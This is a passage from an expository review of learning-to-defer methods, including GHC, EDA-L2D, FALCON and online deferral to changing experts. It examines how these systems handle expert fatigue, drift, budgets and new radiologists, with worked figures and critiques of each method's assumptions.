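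Their most cautious method, which answers only when a question lies between earlier ones with the same label, is impractical here because each question is represented by 4,096 numbers. The system would need more than 4,000 expert answers for a single label before the region between those questions had any volume. They therefore propose a less cautious version, GHC, which measures the distances from a question to the two nearest labelled regions and answers if the smaller distance is at most $\tau$ times the larger. With distances of 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the ratio is 0.6, so the system answers if $\tau=0.7$ and asks an expert if $\tau=0.5$.

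The test of GHC used questions from Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups so that the questions in each group could share one answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a request to the expert lost 1 and a wrong answer lost 10, so answering had a higher expected score than asking only if the chance of being right was above 82%. GHC had lower regret than the three alternatives. Two of these stopped asking experts after an initial phase, and their regret kept growing at a nearly constant rate.

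Some changes are easy to handle in such a system. If a company changes its refund policy, it can edit the answer for that group of questions without retraining anything. New topics are harder because GHC uses only the ratio of the distances, and the best values of $\tau$ in the tests were quite high. With $\tau=0.95$, a question that is 0.9 from one region and 1.0 from the next gets an automatic answer, even if it resembles nothing the experts have labelled. A limit on the distance itself would send such questions to an expert.

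## Experts who tire, leave or are replaced

The question-answering systems above count every expert answer as correct, so they can't respond when an expert gets worse, as a hospital's system must. In the X-ray example from the beginning, the radiologist was more accurate than the model in the early morning but less accurate by late morning. Mou and colleagues built EDA-L2D for this problem, with a deferral rule that uses the time and the expert's recent results.

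### How much accuracy varies over a day

Mou and colleagues took their daily pattern from a study by Vosshenrich and others of 117,402 reports by radiology residents. The study compared each preliminary report with the final version that a senior radiologist had reviewed. The two versions generally became less alike over the working day, with a partial recovery around lunch that weakened towards the end of the week. These differences don't show how many diagnoses were wrong, because a senior radiologist may also reword a correct report.

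*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. It also mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the typical load was 50.

Large declines seem to be rare in short, easy sessions. Mou and colleagues examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy from the first half of the session to the second, and nine of those 18 had failed the attention checks.

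### A deferral rule with a memory

Like ordinary learning to defer, EDA-L2D compares the expert with the model, but it lets the expert's accuracy depend on $t$, the case's position in the sequence, such as fifth among the day's X-rays.

One version of EDA-L2D learns a separate deferral output for each position in a sequence, so for sequences of 50 cases it has 50 deferral outputs and one shared classifier. The adjustment for each position is fixed after training and doesn't respond to the expert's results on the day.

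The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary $z_t$ from one case to the next:

$$z_t=\psi(z_{t-1},\,f_t,\,\hat m_{t-1}).$$

Here $f_t$ describes the current X-ray, and $\hat m_{t-1}$ is 1 if the expert was right on the previous case and 0 if not. The network computes its deferral output from $z_t$. If the model handled the previous case itself, there is no new expert result, so the system reuses the last one it observed.

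Repeating an old result could mislead the network, because it gets a new result at every step in training. Suppose the radiologist is equally likely to be fresh, with 90% accuracy, or tired, with 75%. One mistake makes "tired" 2.5 times as likely as "fresh". If the model then keeps the next four cases, the network receives the same mistake five times. Five separate mistakes would make "tired" almost 100 times as likely. The network may not react that strongly, but nothing in its input marks the result as old. A separate value for "no new result" would be an easy fix.

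### Results with simulated fatigue

On CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues converted the records of three of the 18 declining annotators into accuracy curves over 50 images. Simulated experts followed these curves in both training and testing. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of the 200 original images and then got much worse. Annotator 1004 had a brief collapse and recovered, and annotator 54 declined more gently in the second half. The table gives the percentage of images each system got right. The ordinary method is Mozannar and Sontag's, which uses no information about time.

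| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One deferral output per position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, results only every 10 images | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, no results | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

The recurrent network's largest gain was with annotator 454, who failed the attention checks and may have stopped trying rather than become tired. Its gains with the other two annotators, who passed the checks, were 2.2 and 0.9 points.

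Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. This is reassuring because real annotators, unlike the simulated experts, make more mistakes on difficult images. But the same answers produced the training curves, so the test can't show whether an annotator would get worse at the same point in another session.

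For chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist followed the daily pattern from the study of residents' reports. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the system scores a random X-ray with a certain finding, such as a fracture, higher than a random one without it. The recurrent network raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 with the pattern for residents in general, and from 0.774 to 0.806 with the pattern for the emergency department.

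These gains come from a stress test. Mou and colleagues first scaled the pattern so that the radiologist's accuracy varied between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range among individual radiologists on this collection of X-rays. That variation was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they increased it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. Even the original range may not show how much fatigue affects accuracy, because its two ends come from different findings rather than different times of day. A hospital whose radiologists tire only moderately may therefore gain little from a deferral rule that changes over time.

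The third test used sequences of ten tweets and invented curves for the expert's accuracy. When the expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the recurrent network raised the system's accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. When the expert started at 65% and improved with practice, the network raised the system's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%.

### Why live results add so little

On CIFAR-10, withholding all of the expert's results after training reduced the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of its advantage came from the time pattern it had learned. The simulated expert always got worse at the same point in the sequence, so position alone predicted the expert's accuracy well.

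Single results are also weak evidence of whether a radiologist is tired. If accuracy is 90% when fresh and 75% when tired, a radiologist is 2.5 times as likely to make a mistake when tired, but only 1.2 times as likely to be right when fresh. It therefore takes about five right answers to offset one mistake. To tell the two accuracy levels apart with a 10% risk of error either way, the system would need about 40 results, which is most of a day's work at 50 cases a day.

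In radiology, the true labels would often arrive too late to track fatigue within a day. A laboratory test or the later course of an illness may take days or weeks to reveal them, while the longest delay tested was ten images. The bottom row of the table is therefore probably the most realistic for this kind of fatigue.

Live results help more when the expert departs from the usual pattern. In one test, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated annotators' accuracy by 15 points for five images at a time. With annotator 1004, the recurrent network's lead over the ordinary method shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7 during these dips, and 0.4 points of that remaining lead came from live results. With annotator 54, the network would have fallen slightly behind the ordinary method without live results.

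The recurrent network can also make results worse outside the pattern it learned. When Mou and colleagues ran the sequences for ten images longer than in training and made annotator 54 ten points less accurate than at the end of the curve, the network did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary method. The timetable version, which reused its last deferral output, stayed ahead in every such test.

Even when results arrive promptly, they cover only deferred cases. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert recovers, and suggest gathering results by deferring occasionally, as random review does. It takes about 40 results to tell a fresh radiologist from a tired one, so random review is better suited to changes that last for weeks than to a slump of a few hours.

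### What EDA-L2D takes for granted

EDA-L2D needs a human prediction for every case in its training sequences. No existing dataset had such predictions, so Mou and colleagues simulated the experts. For CIFAR-10, they used 900 training sequences of 50 images. If each sequence were a radiologist's working day, a hospital would need about four years of complete readings from one person, including the X-rays the model could have handled.

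The method also assumes that the diagnoses don't get harder. Suppose a new variant of a disease lowers the radiologist's accuracy from 90% to 75% and the model's from 80% to 50%. The live results show the radiologist's decline, but the network receives no results for the model. It may respond as it would to a tired radiologist and assign the cases to the model, although the model is wrong half the time. The hospital would have to check the model's answers on the same cases to tell expert drift from concept drift.

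A system that tracks accuracy by the hour also creates a detailed record of each employee's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use this record to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using it only for deferral decisions.

### Counting the cases an expert has read

Zhang and colleagues tie fatigue to the amount of work instead of the time. In their system, FALCON, the expert's accuracy depends on $\rho$, the number of cases deferred so far in the session. After a short warm-up, accuracy falls from its peak along the curve

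$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+\exp\big(k(\rho-\rho_{\text{half}})\big)}.$$

With a peak accuracy of 100%, a floor of 70%, $k=0.1$ and $\rho_{\text{half}}=37.5$, the expert is right on about 96% of cases after 20 deferrals and 73% after 60.

When an expert tires, each deferral makes them less accurate on later cases, so giving the current case to whoever is more likely to get it right can be a mistake. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time on the first case they review in a session and 80% on the second. An easy case arrives, followed by a hard one, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy case and 60% on the hard one. A system that compares accuracies case by case would defer both, for an expected 1.75 correct decisions. If the model handles the easy case instead, the expert is still fresh for the hard one, and the expected number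 rises to 1.85.

FALCON learns such trade-offs by trial and error on simulated sessions. It receives a reward for each correct decision and a penalty when the share of deferred cases falls outside a set range. The simulated expert's fatigue curve is drawn at random for each session. Training took ten million iterations, which is feasible only with a simulated expert.

Once deployed, FALCON's deferral rule uses only the case and the number of earlier deferrals. The system always has that number, so label censoring doesn't affect it. But the rule gets no information about the expert's mistakes, so it can't detect how quickly the person on duty is tiring. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest this matters little if the fatigue curve is of a familiar type. Training for one particular curve instead of a range improved accuracy by at most about 0.7 points.

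FALCON was more accurate than four methods that assume constant expert accuracy, when each method's accuracy was averaged over different shares of deferred cases. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, FALCON scored 74.0% and the best alternative 71.0%. On three other image collections, its lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. With a rapidly tiring expert, its lead on CIFAR-100 grew to 4.2 points. But it also led by 0.8 points when the expert hardly tired and every method had trained for that expert, so its network or training method may account for part of the advantage.

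In FALCON, the expert never recovers within a session and starts the next one fully fresh. A radiologist in this model is therefore as tired after lunch as before, which conflicts with the partial midday recovery in the residents' reports. Easy cases also tire the modeled expert as much as hard ones.

The two systems differ most when the model defers no cases for an hour. In Mou and colleagues' setting, the radiologist's accuracy keeps changing with position in the sequence, while in FALCON it does not change. Which is more realistic depends on what the radiologist does during that hour. A system could use the time, the number of cases and the length of the last break, all of which a hospital can record without true labels.

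### Experts on changing shifts

A hospital also has to decide which radiologist gets a case when the people on duty change. Dang and colleagues designed a method for a pool of experts who come and go. It learns while it runs, so it doesn't need a training set with everyone's predictions. For each case, it does the following:

1. It computes a score for every possible label and for every expert on duty. Each score is a weighted sum of the case's features.
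2. It usually takes the action with the highest score, which means giving that label or deferring to that expert. With probability $\gamma_t$, it picks one of the available actions at random instead.
3. It receives a signal that shows whether the label or the expert was right.
4. If the action was right, it adjusts the weights to raise that action's score relative to the others. With more than two actions to choose from, a wrong one leaves the weights unchanged.

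The adjustment is inversely proportional to the chance of picking the action. With four labels, three experts and $\gamma_t=7\%$, the favourite action has a 94% chance of being picked and each of the other six has a 1% chance. A success by one of those six is therefore weighted by 100. A bank could apply the same inverse-probability weighting to its random reviews.

Dang and colleagues' proof sets the rate of random actions to $\gamma_t=t^{-1/3}$, after a few initial cases at 50%. The rate is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth, which gives about 15,000 random actions in the first million cases. With four labels and three experts, more than half of these would be random labels. Random labels may be acceptable for sorting news articles, but a hospital can't give patients random diagnoses.

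An expert's weights don't change while they are off duty, so a radiologist back from two weeks' holiday starts with the same scores as before. This seems a sensible default. But the list of possible experts is fixed from the start, so "varying experts" covers changes in the availability of known people, not the arrival of new colleagues.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Expected regret over $T$ cases grows at most in proportion to $N^{3/2}T^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of labels plus the number of experts. The upper bound on average regret per case falls to about a fifth of its value as the number of cases rises from 10,000 to a million. Doubling $N$ makes the bound almost three times as high.

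Regret is measured against the best single set of weights for the whole run. Suppose radiologist A is right 90% of the time in the first half of 10,000 cases and 50% in the second, and radiologist B is the reverse. If the features don't include the date, a fixed rule can't do better than 70%, or about 3,000 errors. Switching from A to B halfway would cause only 1,000, so a system with zero regret could still make 2,000 avoidable errors.

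Dang and colleagues explain why the benchmark can't be completely flexible. If the labels are coin flips and the benchmark can use a different rule for every case, it can always use one that happens to be right, and no learner can match it. A compromise would allow one rule for each combination of experts on duty, but ten experts have 1,024 possible combinations. Their main results use a benchmark with a single rule.

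The proof also assumes that this single rule is ideal for every case, as measured by the surrogate loss used in training, so it doesn't cover the example with radiologists A and B. Developers can add the date as a feature, but because the scores are weighted sums, the scores can then follow only a steady rise or fall, not a slump followed by a recovery. Dang and colleagues also assume that changes in the experts' accuracy are fixed in advance, whatever the system does. This assumption fails when an expert tires because the system keeps deferring cases, as in FALCON.

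A better guarantee, in which regret grows with the square root of $T$, applies if the top action at every step has at least $1-1/\sqrt{T}$ of the total score across all actions, or 99% for 10,000 cases. The labels' scores always add up to 1 and no expert's score can exceed 1, so an expert's share is at most half. The condition can therefore hold only if one label is almost certain and every available expert is almost always wrong, in which case the system has no reason to defer. Dang and colleagues don't claim that their experiments meet this condition.

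The method also responds more slowly to drift the longer it runs. Between the thousandth and the millionth case, its basic step size falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. By the millionth case, again with four labels and three experts, it tries each alternative to the favourite only about once in 700 cases. If the favourite is an expert who then gets worse, the method could take a long time to replace that expert.

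### Learning whether its own answers were right

Dang and colleagues' system receives feedback on whether its own answer was right in the cases it keeps. This makes the problem much easier than in content moderation or the question-answering system, where only an expert can reveal the model's mistakes. Without that feedback, only the experts' successes would change the weights, so the experts' scores would rise relative to the labels' scores and the system would probably come to defer almost everything.

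Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories. Each of three simulated experts was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. Over the run, their specialities gradually moved to different categories and their availability varied at random. The graphs show that the system mostly sent articles to experts who were right about them, and that its accuracy rose while the experts changed. However, the researchers used different versions of the update rule and exploration rate from those in the proof, and about 6% of the actions were random.

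Another experiment, without drift, used noisy CIFAR-10 photographs and real crowd workers' labels, with extra errors outside each expert's speciality. The system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a simple rule that deferred to a random expert when the classifier was less than 50% confident. But the system deferred about 95% of the images, compared with 55% for the simple rule. The reported figures imply that the classifier was right on about 88% of the images that the simple rule kept. The system had become good at choosing between experts but had almost stopped using the classifier. The penalty for each consultation was only 0.05, so a company with few experts would need a higher penalty or a firm limit on consultations.

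*Online Decision Deferral Under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies such a limit with one expert. As DeSalvo and colleagues describe it, the system sends each case to the model or the expert, and may use the expert only as often as a budget allows. The method assumes a generalised linear model, in which a fixed curve turns a weighted sum of the features into an expected result. A budget makes exploration harder. In the example with four labels and three experts, Dang and colleagues' schedule makes about 6,400 random requests to experts in the first million cases. These alone would exceed a budget of 5,000. Drift is another reason to keep part of the budget for later, since a system that uses it all up early can't check whether the expert has changed.

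### A new colleague

When a new radiologist joins, there are no past results to learn from. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train one deferral rule for many experts and adapt it to a newcomer with a small set of examples. For each example, the system needs the features $x_b$, the true label $y_b$ and the newcomer's prediction $m_b$. A network $\gamma$ turns each example into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists serves as a profile of the expert:

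$$\psi=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b).$$

The deferral rule then uses both the new case and the profile. A refined version gives more weight to examples that resemble the new case, so for a picture of a car, the expert's earlier answers on cars count most. Some methods for filling in missing predictions also profile experts from a few examples, but here the profile changes the deferral rule immediately, without retraining.

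Tailor and colleagues suggest that a doctor could diagnose a few old cases as a warm-up before each shift. The main problem with a deferral system's own records is that they lack human predictions for the cases the model keeps. The hospital can include the kinds of case that the model normally keeps in the warm-up, because it chooses the cases and already has their true labels. The warm-up could also reveal a recent decline in the doctor's accuracy, though Tailor and colleagues leave experts who change after training to future work.

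The warm-up would take a lot of time. The experiments used 50 examples per expert for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. For a radiologist who reads 50 cases a day, 50 examples would double that day's workload and, if Zhang and colleagues' fatigue curve is right, leave the radiologist tired before the first real case. A hospital could run the warm-up once for each newcomer but could hardly repeat it every morning.

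Learning a real radiologist's strengths may also take more than 50 examples. The simulated experts were perfect on a few classes, and in the most varied group they were barely better than guessing on the rest. With ten classes, 50 examples provide about five per class. An expert who mostly guesses on a class would almost never get all five right, so the specialities are easy to spot. Five examples can't reliably distinguish a radiologist with 90% accuracy on some finding from one with 75% accuracy, because the first gets all five right 59% of the time and the second does so 24% of the time.

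In the tests, half of the ten experts were new to the system. The adaptive methods sent cases to experts who were more often right about them, which gave higher overall accuracy than a deferral rule based on the average expert. This advantage was smaller when the experts were more alike. The newcomers came from the same simulated population as the training experts, so the tests don't show what happens if a hospital starts hiring from a different specialty or if new guidelines change how all its radiologists read X-rays.

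When Tailor and colleagues tested the system with no examples from an expert, the model kept nearly 99% of cases. They call this safe, because the system has no information about the expert. But if a hospital relies on ordinary deferrals to assess its staff, a new radiologist would receive hardly any cases and would build up a record very slowly, however good they were. Tailor and colleagues also describe a deferral rule for the average expert, which a hospital could use for newcomers until it had enough of their results.
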